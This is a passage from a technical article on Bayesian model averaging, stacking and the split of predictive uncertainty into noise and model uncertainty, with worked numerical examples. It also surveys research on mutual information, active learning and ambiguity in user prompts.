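Averaging also has theoretical support. Steel notes that it gives the best expected logarithmic score and the lowest expected squared error. But both expectations assume that the true model and its parameters are drawn from the forecaster's own priors, and the model weights can be very sensitive to those priors.

Suppose a bus timetable gives an average journey time of 30 minutes. A commuter times 100 journeys and gets a mean of 30.5, with a known noise variance of 4, so the mean has a standard error of 0.2. One model fixes the true average at 30, and the other gives it a normal prior centred on 30. Each model has a prior probability of 1/2.

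| Standard deviation of the prior on the free average | Posterior weight of the free model | Its mean forecast for the next journey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.80 | 30.48 |
| 2 minutes | 0.69 | 30.50 |
| 10 minutes | 0.31 | 30.50 |
| 100 minutes | 0.04 | 30.50 |

The prior hardly affects the free model's forecast, because 100 journeys outweigh it, but it does determine which model gets most of the weight. A wide prior puts most of its probability on averages that fit the data badly, such as 60 minutes, and this lowers the marginal likelihood. Once the prior is wide, making it ten times wider divides the marginal likelihood by about ten.

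With an infinitely wide prior, the free model would get no weight, whatever the commuter recorded. Mattei (2019) discusses this result, the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*. Flat priors often work well for predictions within one model, but they can be disastrous for comparing models. They don't cause this problem for a parameter that appears in every model, such as the noise variance in a set of regressions, because their effect on the marginal likelihoods cancels.

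More data do not remove this sensitivity, because the factor of ten stays in the ratio of marginal likelihoods at every sample size. The factor makes no practical difference once the data favour one model by a factor of a billion, but it can reverse the ranking of two models that fit about equally well, which are the models a forecaster has most reason to average.

Hoeting and colleagues advise making the prior wide enough to be roughly flat over the plausible parameter values, and not much wider. A common default contains about as much information as one observation, which in the bus example means a standard deviation of 2 minutes. This default leads to the BIC approximation, and critics think the default favours simple models too much. The details of the prior matter more in some cases than in others. BMS Add-ons, a site for users of a model-averaging package, repeated the body-fat study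 in *Replicating the Body Fat Example from "Bayesian Model Averaging"* with a slightly different prior on the coefficients. The best model's share rose from 14 to 20 percent, but the estimated importance of each measurement barely changed.

The prior over models also needs care. Giving all 8,192 body-fat models equal probability favors mid-sized ones, with 42 percent of the total going to regressions with six or seven inputs because there are so many of them. Near-duplicates cause a similar distortion. If a list contains one linear model and nine almost identical curved ones, equal priors give the curved models a combined prior probability of 90 percent. Edward George, in another comment on Hoeting and colleagues' paper, proposed "dilution" priors, which make similar models share their probability.

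### Why the list of models has to be limited

Including every possible model and using the data to choose between them may not be safer, because the number of possibilities grows much faster than the amount of evidence. Draper's example of ten yes-or-no outcomes has 1,023 free probabilities, and twenty outcomes would have 1,048,575.

Suppose a forecaster has a uniform prior over all possible joint distributions of eleven coin flips. By symmetry, every sequence of eleven flips has the same predictive probability, 1/2048. After ten heads in a row, the two remaining sequences are equally probable, so the forecaster still gives the next flip a 50 percent chance of heads. The forecaster learns nothing from the first ten flips because the prior includes no assumption linking one flip to another.

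Even a restricted list of models can be too long to compute, since thirty optional inputs give more than a billion regressions. Sroka and colleagues describe two common shortcuts. *Occam's window* drops any model whose posterior probability is far below the best model's, say by a factor of 20, and may also drop models that have a simpler and more probable version. The other is a random walk that visits each model in proportion to its posterior probability. George warned that Occam's window can badly distort the average when a large group of similar models holds much of the probability but each one has too little to be kept.

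### How the weights can become overconfident

Bayes' rule distributes probability only among the models being compared. Mattei notes that a model's weight is formally the probability that it is true, given that one of the models is true. When none is true, Mattei prefers to interpret the weight more loosely, as the probability that the model is the most useful one available. But a weight near one may then mean only that the other models are worse.

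One model may get almost all the weight even when it is no closer to the truth than the others. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two models on the list give it a 40 percent and a 60 percent chance of heads, so they are equally wrong. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60 percent model by 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. The logarithm of the odds therefore follows a random walk, which tends to move further from zero as the number of flips grows. The chance that one of the models has more than 99 percent of the weight is about 27 percent after 100 flips, 73 percent after 1,000 and 91 percent after 10,000.

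Suppose a fair coin lands heads 520 times in 1,000 tosses, which is an ordinary result. The odds are then about 11 million to one in favor of the model that predicts 60 percent heads over the one that predicts 40 percent, so the weighted average prediction is 0.60. An equally weighted average would be 0.50, the coin's true probability of heads.

*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) reports the same behaviour in published research. One case is a well-known 2007 comparison of nine versions of a macroeconomic model, in which one version had a posterior probability of 0.99. The economists had carried on with the base version, whose probability was 0.01. Oelrich and colleagues resampled blocks of the original time series to create 1,000 alternative datasets and recalculated the probabilities for each. In 35 percent of these datasets, one version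 had a probability above 0.99, but which version it was varied between datasets, with five different versions exceeding 0.99 at least once.

The other case used brain scans to study which of three regions first receives the signal when people hear intelligible speech. The published analysis gave one region a probability of 1.00. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 subjects, a noticeable share of the samples conclusively supported a different region.

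Resampling only approximates new data, particularly for a time series. Still, if one of the listed models were true and the probabilities of 0.99 were justified, conclusive results would rarely favor different models.

For linear regressions with a known noise variance, Oelrich and colleagues also derived how much the logarithm of the Bayes factor varies from one sample to another. It varies more when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each has many parameters that the other lacks, and when they underestimate the noise. Large, flexible models easily meet the last two conditions. The first can result from following Draper's advice on choosing a list of models. Draper recommended "staking out the corners in model space", which means including plausible structures with very different predictions. Oelrich and colleagues agree that this works when many models fill the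 space between the corners, but it makes false confidence likely when there are only a few models.

### Replacing the list with a larger model

One way to include the possibilities between models is *continuous model expansion*, which embeds the models in a family with an adjustable parameter. For the coin, the forecaster would replace the 40 and 60 percent models with one model in which the probability of heads can take any value from 0 to 1. After 520 heads in 1,000 flips, a uniform prior gives a prediction of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.016, so the prediction is no longer pulled towards 0.60.

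In Draper's historical example, physicists' accepted value for the speed of light changed every twenty years or so by more than the earlier error bars allowed. Physicists had calculated those error bars by assuming that experiments differed only through random error. An expanded model gives each experiment its own unknown bias and estimates how large such biases tend to be. It includes the old model as the special case in which all the biases are zero, and it gives wider and better-calibrated error bars.

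Gelman and Rubin (1995), in *Avoiding model selection in Bayesian social research*, criticized the BIC-based methods of Adrian Raftery, one of Hoeting's co-authors. They agreed that the methods could improve on classical tests, but argued that the methods are designed for the wrong goal and achieve the right one only in special circumstances.

Expansion still requires judgement, because the forecaster has to choose a family and a prior on the new parameter. Some alternatives, such as distinct scenarios for the oil market, have no natural continuum between them. Expansion also doesn't cover possibilities that nobody has thought of. Draper considers reserving some probability for an "other" category, but concludes that there is no principled way to decide how much to reserve or what predictions to assign to it.

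### Choosing weights by predictive performance

*Stacking* keeps the list but changes how the forecaster sets the weights. Instead of asking which model produced the data, it looks for the mixture that best predicts outcomes the models have not seen. Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2024) describe a common version in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support*:

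1. Leave out one example, fit every model to the rest, and record the probability that each gives to the missing outcome.
2. Repeat this for every example.
3. Find the weights, none of them negative and adding up to one, that maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_k w_k\, p(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}, M_k),$$

where $D_{-i}$ is the data without example $i$. The last step is quick, and approximations can avoid refitting every model $n$ times.

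With 520 heads in 1,000 flips, stacking gives the 60 percent model a weight of 0.6 and the 40 percent model a weight of 0.4. The mixture predicts heads with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, which matches the observed frequency. Bayesian model averaging predicts heads with probability 0.60 from the same models and data.

Reichelt and colleagues tested stacking on probabilistic programs, which define a statistical model in code. When such a program can branch, each path is effectively a separate model, and standard software averages over the paths with Bayesian weights, often without the user noticing. On artificial and real data, weights chosen for predictive performance were more stable than Bayesian weights and gave better predictions. Even equal weights sometimes beat the Bayesian ones, but they can do very badly in other cases.

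Reichelt and colleagues interpret a model's stacking weight as an estimate of the probability that a new data point comes from that model, as if a model were drawn at random for each point. This differs from a posterior probability, so a weight of 0.6 does not mean that the coin has a 60 percent chance of being biased to 0.6. A useful model can also get a weight of zero if another model makes nearly the same predictions slightly better.

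This difference affects the three-part variance. For the stacked coin models, the formula gives 0.24 of noise and 0.0096 of disagreement between models. The coin is fair, so its actual variance of 0.25 is all noise. The disagreement term arises only because stacking builds a good forecast from two bad models, so it does not measure doubt about the coin.

A forecaster can also keep the weights unchanged and correct the final interval. *Conformal prediction* does this by comparing possible outcomes with recorded ones, and achieves a chosen coverage even when the model is wrong, as long as new cases resemble the old. *CBMA* (2025) combines it with Bayesian model averaging and reports that, on California housing data, the resulting intervals are more stable than those from conformal versions of single models. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025) extends the approach to other weighting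 methods and to data in which successive outcomes depend on each other.

Stacking and conformal prediction both need recorded outcomes from conditions like those being forecast. The shuttle engineers had none for 31°F, because all 23 flights took place at 53°F or above. At those temperatures, five of the six structures made almost the same predictions, so scoring them on those flights could not have shown which one to trust at 31°F.

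## Splitting the total uncertainty into a noise part and a model part

The law of total variance splits the variance of a predicted numerical outcome into noise and model uncertainty. When the outcome is a label, researchers usually split the entropy instead.

### Deriving the entropy split

Suppose a forecaster draws parameters $\theta$ from the posterior, and then an outcome $y$ from the likelihood with those parameters. For every such pair,

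$$-\log p(y \mid x, D) = -\log p(y \mid x, \theta) + \log \frac{p(y \mid x, \theta)}{p(y \mid x, D)},$$

because $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ cancels on the right. Now average each term over all the pairs. The left side becomes the entropy of the averaged prediction. On the right, $-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$ becomes the average entropy of the individual predictions, and the logarithm of the ratio becomes their average KL divergence from the averaged prediction. That average divergence is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the parameters, so

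$$H[y \mid x, D] = \mathrm{E}_\theta\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[y; \theta \mid x, D].$$

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains why the expected entropy represents the noise. Fixing the parameters removes uncertainty about them, so any remaining entropy is noise. Because the right parameters are unknown, the forecaster averages this remaining entropy over the posterior. The mutual information is how much the entropy of the outcome would fall, on average, if the forecaster learned the parameters. It is zero when every plausible setting of the parameters gives the same prediction.

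For an ensemble, the standard estimate according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) is the mutual information. To calculate it, the forecaster averages the members' probabilities, computes the entropy of that average, and subtracts the average of the members' own entropies.

Suppose two equally weighted models each give a probability that an X-ray shows pneumonia. In all three cases below, their average prediction is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit.

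| The two predictions | Noise (expected entropy) | Model uncertainty (mutual information) | The same split for the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.25 = 0 + 0.25 |

When the predictions are 0.9 and 0.1, each has an entropy of 0.469 bits, which leaves 0.531 of the total 1 bit for the disagreement. Each has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and lies 0.4 from the average, so the disagreement adds 0.4² = 0.16. Model uncertainty is therefore 53 percent of the entropy but 64 percent of the variance, so whether most of the uncertainty is noise can depend on the measure.

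The formula also works for numerical outcomes, but the noise part then has no natural zero because its value depends on the units. For the commuter who timed four bus journeys, the noise variance was 4 and the variance of the mean was 1. The total entropy is 3.21 bits, with 3.05 from noise and 0.16 from mutual information. If the commuter records the times in hours instead of minutes, the total becomes −2.70 bits and the noise −2.86, while the mutual information is still 0.16. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (Goring, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026) treats such negative values as a drawback of using entropy to measure uncertainty.

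### From choosing experiments to describing predictions

Statisticians used mutual information to choose experiments long before anyone used it to describe a prediction. Lindley proposed this use in 1956, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, for experiments that aim to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. His measure is the amount by which an experiment's result is expected to reduce the entropy of the parameters. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, call it "Lindley's measure" and note that statisticians also use it to develop priors and likelihoods.

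Lindley's version, which is calculated from uncertainty about the parameters, gives the same number as the entropy split, which is calculated from uncertainty about the outcome. With the models that predict 0.9 and 0.1, the forecaster has 1 bit of uncertainty about which model is right before seeing the outcome. Either outcome gives one model a posterior probability of 0.9, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The outcome therefore provides 0.531 bits of information about the models.

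Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used this symmetry in *active learning*, where the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. They computed the mutual information from the entropy of the outcome, which requires only the current posterior. Using the entropy of the parameters would require a new posterior for every candidate input and every possible label, and that entropy is not well defined in a model with infinitely many parameters. Their method, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), selects the input with the largest mutual information, where the averaged prediction is uncertain but individual parameter settings give confident predictions.

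Selecting the input with the largest total entropy can waste labels. Suppose two models both predict 0.5 for one image, and predict 0.9 and 0.2 for another. The total entropy is 1 bit for the first image and 0.993 bits for the second, so a learner that uses total entropy selects the first, even though its label is pure noise according to both models. The mutual information is 0 for the first image and 0.397 bits for the second, so BALD selects the second.

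Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight other methods on three artificial datasets, eight real classification datasets and three preference tasks. The total-entropy method did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the class boundary. Across the classification datasets, every other method needed more labels on average than BALD to reach the same accuracy. The closest competitor needed a median of 1.4 extra labels, even though it had access to the test inputs, unlike BALD. Total entropy did as well as BALD on many of the real datasets, which suggests that these contained little noise.

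Houlsby and colleagues used the formula to learn about the parameters. Bickford Smith and colleagues trace its later use, describing how uncertain a prediction is, to Yarin Gal, whose 2016 thesis described total uncertainty as the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. In 2017, Gal, Riashat Islam and Zoubin Ghahramani applied the entropy formula to that sum. Researchers now also use mutual information to decide when a classifier should abstain and to detect inputs unlike its training data.

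### Ignorance and contradiction

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the mathematics of the split but dispute what the two parts mean. They list properties that a measure of model uncertainty should have and argue that mutual information lacks several of them.

Their main example is a uniform distribution over the probability $\theta$ of a yes-or-no outcome, which many people take to represent complete ignorance. The averaged prediction is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. The expected entropy is

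$$\int_0^1 \big[-\theta \ln \theta - (1-\theta)\ln(1-\theta)\big]\, d\theta = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12 \text{ nat} \approx 0.721 \text{ bits}.$$

The mutual information is the remaining 0.279 bits. Two models that predict 0.8 and 0.2 give about the same value, and two models that predict 1 and 0 give a full bit. Wimmer and colleagues consider this ordering backwards, because someone who has narrowed the possibilities to two knows more than someone who has ruled nothing out. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

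One reply is that the figure of 0.279 bits is for a single outcome. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, one flip shows which, and later flips add nothing. If its bias could be anything, one flip reveals little, but later flips keep adding information. In that case, the mutual information between the bias and a series of flips is 0.48 bits for two flips, 1.03 for seven and 1.23 for ten. For the two contradictory models, it stays at 1 bit however long the series is. So from seven flips onwards, the forecaster who knows nothing about the bias has the larger model uncertainty. The objection, like the case for joint predictions, is therefore an argument against judging ignorance from one outcome.

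Requiring the uniform distribution to score highest also conflicts with another property on the list, that model uncertainty should rise when beliefs spread out around the same average. If we replace each possible bias $\theta$ in the uniform distribution by 1 with probability $\theta$ and by 0 otherwise, the beliefs spread out around the same average and become the pair of contradictory models. Any measure that always rises with such a spread must therefore rank this pair above the uniform distribution.

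Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, show that mutual information never falls when beliefs spread out around a fixed average. Wimmer and colleagues, who included all three, had earlier stated that it can, but the two cases in their example have different averages. They compare two models that predict 0.45 and 0.95, which average 0.7, with a uniform distribution, which averages 0.5. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) still repeats the earlier claim.

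Another objection is that mutual information changes when a distribution of beliefs shifts without changing shape. Wimmer and colleagues shift a uniform distribution from the range 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.85 and report that the mutual information doubles, from 0.04 to 0.08 bits. But the exact values are 0.039 and 0.043, which agree with a later calculation in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026). The effect is small here but can be large for probabilities near 0 or 1. The mutual information is 0.007 bits if two models predict 0.45 and 0.55, but about seven times as much, 0.052 bits, if they predict 0.9 and 1.

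Whether the larger value near 1 is a fault depends on the use. It is right for someone choosing what to observe next, because a single failure rules out a model that gives failures zero probability, whereas telling a probability of 0.45 from 0.55 reliably takes hundreds of observations. More generally, Alamri and colleagues argue that the properties on the list are constraints on the loss function. Mutual information follows from scoring predictions by their logarithm, which makes a given difference in probability matter more near 0 and 1.

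The objection to the noise part, which is harder to answer, is that the expected entropy is an average over the forecaster's beliefs, so it changes with what the forecaster knows. Someone with a uniform prior calculates 0.721 bits of noise for any coin. The true figure is 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.469 for one that lands heads nine times in ten, and 0 for one with two heads. Wimmer and colleagues therefore question whether the two parts should be added. If total uncertainty and model uncertainty both start at the same maximum, subtracting one from the other leaves no noise, even for a fair coin. They argue that the difference would at best be a lower limit on the noise.

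Their experiments show the same dependence in neural networks. They trained networks on increasing fractions of two image collections and estimated the split with ensembles of ten networks and with an approximate posterior around a single network. In three of the four combinations of image collection and method, the estimated noise fell as the training set grew, although the images stayed the same. When they shrank the images to 3 by 3 pixels, the estimated noise rose, but the mutual information usually stayed very low even though accuracy had collapsed. This low-resolution result is weaker evidence against the split, because shrinking an image mainly removes information from the input, and that loss should appear as noise.

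### What the alternatives give up

Hofman and colleagues derive a family of splits from *proper scoring rules*, which are losses that a forecaster can expect to minimise by reporting their true beliefs. The total uncertainty is the loss the forecaster expects from the averaged prediction. The noise part is the loss they would still expect if they learned the right parameters before predicting. The model part is the difference between the two.

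Logarithmic loss gives the entropy split. The Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, gives a variance split. Zero-one loss, which counts wrong predictions, gives a split based on how often the forecaster would pick the wrong label. The table shows the model part under each loss for several beliefs about the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For such outcomes, the model part under the Brier score is twice the variance shown.

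| Possible probabilities, equally weighted | Mutual information, in bits | Variance | Zero-one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 or 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| 0.9 or 1 | 0.052 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 0.45 or 0.55 | 0.007 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

All three versions rank the contradictory pair above the uniform distribution, so changing the loss does not answer Wimmer and colleagues' main objection.

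*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) applies the variance split to each class separately, treating the label as a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is it a cat?". A doctor could then see that a model is unsure about one disease. *An Isotropic Approach* adopts this measure because it avoids the violations attributed to mutual information, but a uniform distribution over a class's probability still has only a third of the largest possible variance. Shifting all the predictions by the same amount does not change the model part, so it is the same for predictions of 0.9 or 1 as for 0.45 or 0.55. The measure can therefore understate doubt about whether a rare outcome is possible at all.

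*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tries to keep both advantages by splitting an approximation of mutual information by class. Each class contributes in proportion to the variance of its predicted probability divided by its average, so the same variance counts fifty times as much for a class with an average of 0.01 as for one with an average of 0.5. The approximation is reliable only when the predictions for a class are roughly symmetric around their average.

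For numerical outcomes, the model part of the variance measures only disagreement about the mean. Suppose one model predicts that a bus will take about 30 minutes, and another predicts about 20 or about 40 minutes with equal probability. Both means are 30, so the model part of the variance is zero. The mutual information is close to 1 bit if the predicted times barely overlap, because a single journey would nearly always show which model was right. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) uses mutual information for this reason.

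The zero-one version counts only disagreement that affects the chosen label. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.9, both choose "yes", so the measured model uncertainty is zero, even though the first model's prediction implies four times as many errors. In Hofman and colleagues' experiments, the zero-one version was still consistently the best for choosing which examples to label, while mutual information was the best for detecting inputs from outside the training distribution. The measure of total uncertainty worked best for deciding when to abstain if it used the same loss as the task. These results give a practitioner more guidance than the list of desirable properties does, because they connect each measure to a use.

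Other researchers have kept the KL divergence but changed what it compares. One proposal averages the divergence between every pair of models. Alamri and colleagues show that this average can be infinite. This happens whenever one model gives zero probability to a label that another gives a positive probability. For example, if one model gives three labels the probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and another gives each label 1/3, the average is infinite but the mutual information is only 0.19 bits.

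A more radical alternative is to keep a set of plausible distributions without weighting them by probability. *probly* (2026) names the generalised Hartley measure as the standard measure of model uncertainty for such sets, and the highest entropy of any distribution in the set as the standard measure of noise. For a yes-or-no outcome, the Hartley measure is the width of the range of possible probabilities. It is 0.8 for a range from 0.1 to 0.9, and reaches its maximum of 1 for complete ignorance, as Wimmer and colleagues wanted.

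However, such sets normally include every mixture of their members, so two models that predict 0 and 1 produce the same set as complete ignorance. The measure therefore no longer ranks ignorance below contradiction, but it cannot distinguish the two. Without weights, one stray model among a hundred also widens the range as much as fifty would, and the forecaster needs another rule to get a single prediction.

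Goring and colleagues propose another uncertainty measure for numerical outcomes, the size of the smallest region that holds a given share of the probability. It is never negative, and shifting the distribution does not change it. But their noise measure uses the true distribution of the outcome, which a forecaster does not know, and their total is the product of its parts instead of the sum.

### Two estimates of what unlimited data would do

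Bickford Smith and colleagues trace much of the dispute to a missing ingredient, the decision that the prediction is for. They define the uncertainty of a predictive distribution $p$ as the loss a forecaster expects from the best available action, judged by the forecaster's own beliefs:

$$h[p] = \min_a \mathrm{E}_{y \sim p}[\ell(a, y)].$$

Here $\ell(a, y)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ when the outcome is $y$. If the action is to guess a single value and the loss is the squared error, the best guess is the mean and $h$ is the variance. If the action is to report a distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability reported for the outcome, the best report is $p$ itself and $h$ is the entropy. Two people with the same forecast may therefore have good reason to measure its uncertainty differently.

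The reducible part is the forecaster's current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that would remain after unlimited new data. Its size depends on the loss, how the model learns and which data arrive. This definition doesn't require a posterior over parameters, so it also applies to models that learn without one. Nobody has unlimited data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the effect of a realistic amount instead.

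Neither part of the entropy split refers to new data. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that the parts are nevertheless estimates of quantities that do. Their starting point is a standard result: under squared error, the best estimate of an unknown quantity is its average over the forecaster's beliefs. Under suitable assumptions, they derive the following:

- The total entropy estimates the average logarithmic loss that the prediction will actually incur.
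- The expected entropy estimates the entropy of the real outcomes, and also the entropy that the prediction would still have after unlimited data.
- The mutual information estimates how far the entropy of the prediction would fall with unlimited data, and also how much one real observation would reveal about the parameters.

The results about unlimited data assume that the data would eventually determine a single setting of the parameters. Even if this assumption holds, the best estimate given the forecaster's beliefs can still be far from the truth.

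For a coin with a uniform prior on its bias, the mutual information before any flips is 0.279 bits. This is the average, over all possible biases, of how much the forecast's entropy would fall after unlimited flips, and it may be badly wrong for a particular coin. If the coin is fair, the forecast stays at 50:50 and its entropy does not fall. The entropy falls by 0.531 bits if the coin lands heads nine times in ten, and by one bit if it always lands heads.

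After a coin lands heads once, the predicted probability of another head is 2/3, with an entropy of 0.918 bits. The mutual information is 0.197 bits, which is how much the entropy is expected to fall with unlimited data. But if the coin is fair, unlimited data will bring the probability back to 1/2 and raise the entropy by 0.082 bits, to 1 bit.

Bickford Smith and colleagues ran simulations with a fair coin and with normally distributed numbers, using 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations and repeating each case with 50 random seeds. They chose models that could represent the truth exactly and updated them without approximation, so all the error came from having too little data. Mutual information was often a poor estimate of how much entropy would fall in the long run, though the estimate improved with more data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) also argues that mutual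 information is not always the part of the uncertainty that more data removes.

Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and others replied in 2026 that such failures are flaws in particular formulas, not in the distinction, which makes sense once researchers state what may change, such as the amount of data, the inputs or the class of models. The coin example is compatible with both positions, because the distinction between noise and an unknown bias is clear there and only the estimate is poor.

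BALD can work despite these errors. In the active-learning tests that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, it chose more useful data even though total entropy usually estimated the long-run fall in entropy better than mutual information did. They suggest that BALD succeeds because it also estimates how much information one new observation gives about the parameters.

For the coin that has landed heads once, the mutual information is 0.197 bits, while one real flip of a fair coin would reduce the entropy of the parameters by 0.123 bits on average. Mutual information is therefore too high by 0.074 bits as an estimate of the one-step gain, compared with an error of 0.279 bits for the long-run change. In the simulations, too, it was closer to the one-step gain than to the long-run change.

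Active learning usually updates the posterior after each small batch of labels, so the one-step gain is the more relevant quantity. The learner also needs only to rank the candidate inputs well, which it can do even with errors in the values used to rank them. But information about parameters is useful only if those parameters affect the predictions someone needs. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore point to methods that choose data by the expected improvement in those predictions. These methods can do better than BALD.

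## Whether model uncertainty is the part that more data removes

Many researchers define model uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove, and data noise as the uncertainty that would remain. They call model uncertainty "reducible" and noise "irreducible". Robin Young, in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, says Kendall and Gal's version of this definition is the most cited in deep learning.

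The definition describes ordinary training fairly well. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles of language models trained on smaller and larger versions of six text-classification datasets. With the larger ensembles, estimated model uncertainty fell on all six datasets as the training data grew, while estimated noise rose on some and fell on others. But the definition can fail, because some noise is reducible and some model uncertainty remains however much more of the same data a forecaster collects.

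### How a new input can remove noise

A die roll is a standard example of noise, but Haußmann and colleagues point out that it is random only for a model that leaves out the physical details. Someone who knew the die's exact position, speed and spin could in principle calculate how it would land. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same argument about a coin toss and concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty are clearly distinct only within a particular model.

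Quantum physics limits this argument. In standard quantum mechanics, no further information would let anyone predict exactly when a radioactive atom will decay. Haußmann and colleagues therefore distinguish between randomness that comes from physical law and randomness that exists only relative to a model. Most of the noise in machine-learning problems comes from what the model leaves out.

Heiss and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area. Suppose half of the houses with a given price and area sell in time. The noise is then 1 bit, however many records of price and area are collected. But if half of these houses are in neighbourhoods where 90 percent sell in time and half are in neighbourhoods where 10 percent do, adding the location to the input reduces the noise to 0.469 bits.

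A useful new input reduces noise on average, but it can increase the noise for a particular case. A small apartment listed at $10 million might have a 1 percent chance of selling within a month, which corresponds to 0.08 bits of noise. If a new input shows that the apartment is a penthouse on Park Avenue, the chance might rise to 50 percent and the noise to 1 bit.

New inputs can also increase model uncertainty, because the model must estimate more parameters from the same records. Suppose the forecaster has 1,000 records of similar houses. Without the location, the estimated share that sell has a variance of about 0.25/1000 = 0.00025. If the forecaster estimates a separate share for each of 50 neighbourhoods, each estimate uses only 20 records. Where the true share is 90 percent, the estimate's variance is about 0.09/20 = 0.0045, 18 times as large. The new input is still worth adding, because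 the noise variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. If location had no effect on sales, the noise variance would stay at 0.25, but the variance of each estimate would still rise to 0.0125.

For this reason, Heiss and colleagues avoid saying that "more data" reduces model uncertainty. In a table of house sales, more rows reduce model uncertainty, while more columns can reduce noise. This rule depends on what counts as a row. If a hospital treats each patient as one row, measuring patients more often adds columns and reduces noise. If it treats each measurement as a row, the same extra measurements reduce model uncertainty.

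The structural engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen argued in 2009 that modellers choose which uncertainties to call aleatoric and which to call epistemic. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* reports their view that modellers use these labels mainly to tell other people which uncertainties they intend to reduce. The article gives the example of a chatbot that is asked a vague question. Its uncertainty about what the user wants is noise if it must answer immediately, but if it can ask a follow-up question, it can reduce that uncertainty without retraining.

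The modeller chooses the label, but the housing market determines how much an extra input, such as location, would help predict sales. Once the inputs are fixed, the amount of noise is fixed too, even if nobody knows it exactly.

### Uncertainty about what the user meant

Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, turn the chatbot example into a formula. Their example of a vague prompt is "Who won the race?", which leaves out which race the user means. Let $x$ be the prompt and $z$ the fully specified question that the user has in mind. The entropy of the answer then has three parts:

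$$H[y \mid x, D] = \mathrm{E}\big[H[y \mid z, \theta]\big] + I[y; z \mid x, \theta] + I[y; \theta \mid x, D].$$

The expected entropy, $\mathrm{E}[H[y \mid z, \theta]]$, is *residual noise*, the average entropy that would remain if the forecaster knew both the user's meaning and the right parameters. $I[y; z \mid x, \theta]$ is *specification uncertainty*, the average reduction in entropy from learning the user's meaning. The last term is the usual mutual information between the outcome and the parameters. Residual noise and specification uncertainty add up to the noise part of the ordinary entropy split.

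Suppose a system gives two runners, Ann and Bea, a 50 percent chance each of being the right answer. The total entropy is 1 bit, but it can have different causes:

| Situation | Residual noise | Specification uncertainty | Model uncertainty | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann won one race and Bea another, and the user may mean either | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | Asking which race |
| The race is clear, but half of an ensemble names Ann and half names Bea | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | A better model |
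| The race is tomorrow and the runners are evenly matched | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | Nothing available now, so the system should abstain or give the odds |

The ordinary split assigns the whole bit of uncertainty to noise both when it is unclear which race is meant and when the race is tomorrow. A system that uses this split would not distinguish the first case, where asking a question could help, from the second, where it could not.

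Two earlier methods, published in 2024 and 2026, also tested how predictions change when someone clarifies the prompt, and classified the uncertainty that remained as model uncertainty. Vashurin and colleagues object that this classification is wrong when the outcome is random even for a clear question. Even a perfect model could not predict with certainty who will win tomorrow's race, and more training would not remove that uncertainty.

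Past prompts and answers cannot show how much of the noise is specification uncertainty. If "Ann" and "Bea" are each right half the time, the records look the same whether users meant different races or the results were random. The forecaster therefore needs other information about what users might mean. In their text experiments, Vashurin and colleagues used a separate language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to write five possible clarifications of each input.

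They then tested whether each part of the uncertainty could detect inputs with missing information. In one test, a system answered questions about a passage of text. They deleted the key information from 1,000 passages and compared these with the intact versions. Another test used 1,971 questions without a passage, of which 1,141 had more than one meaning.

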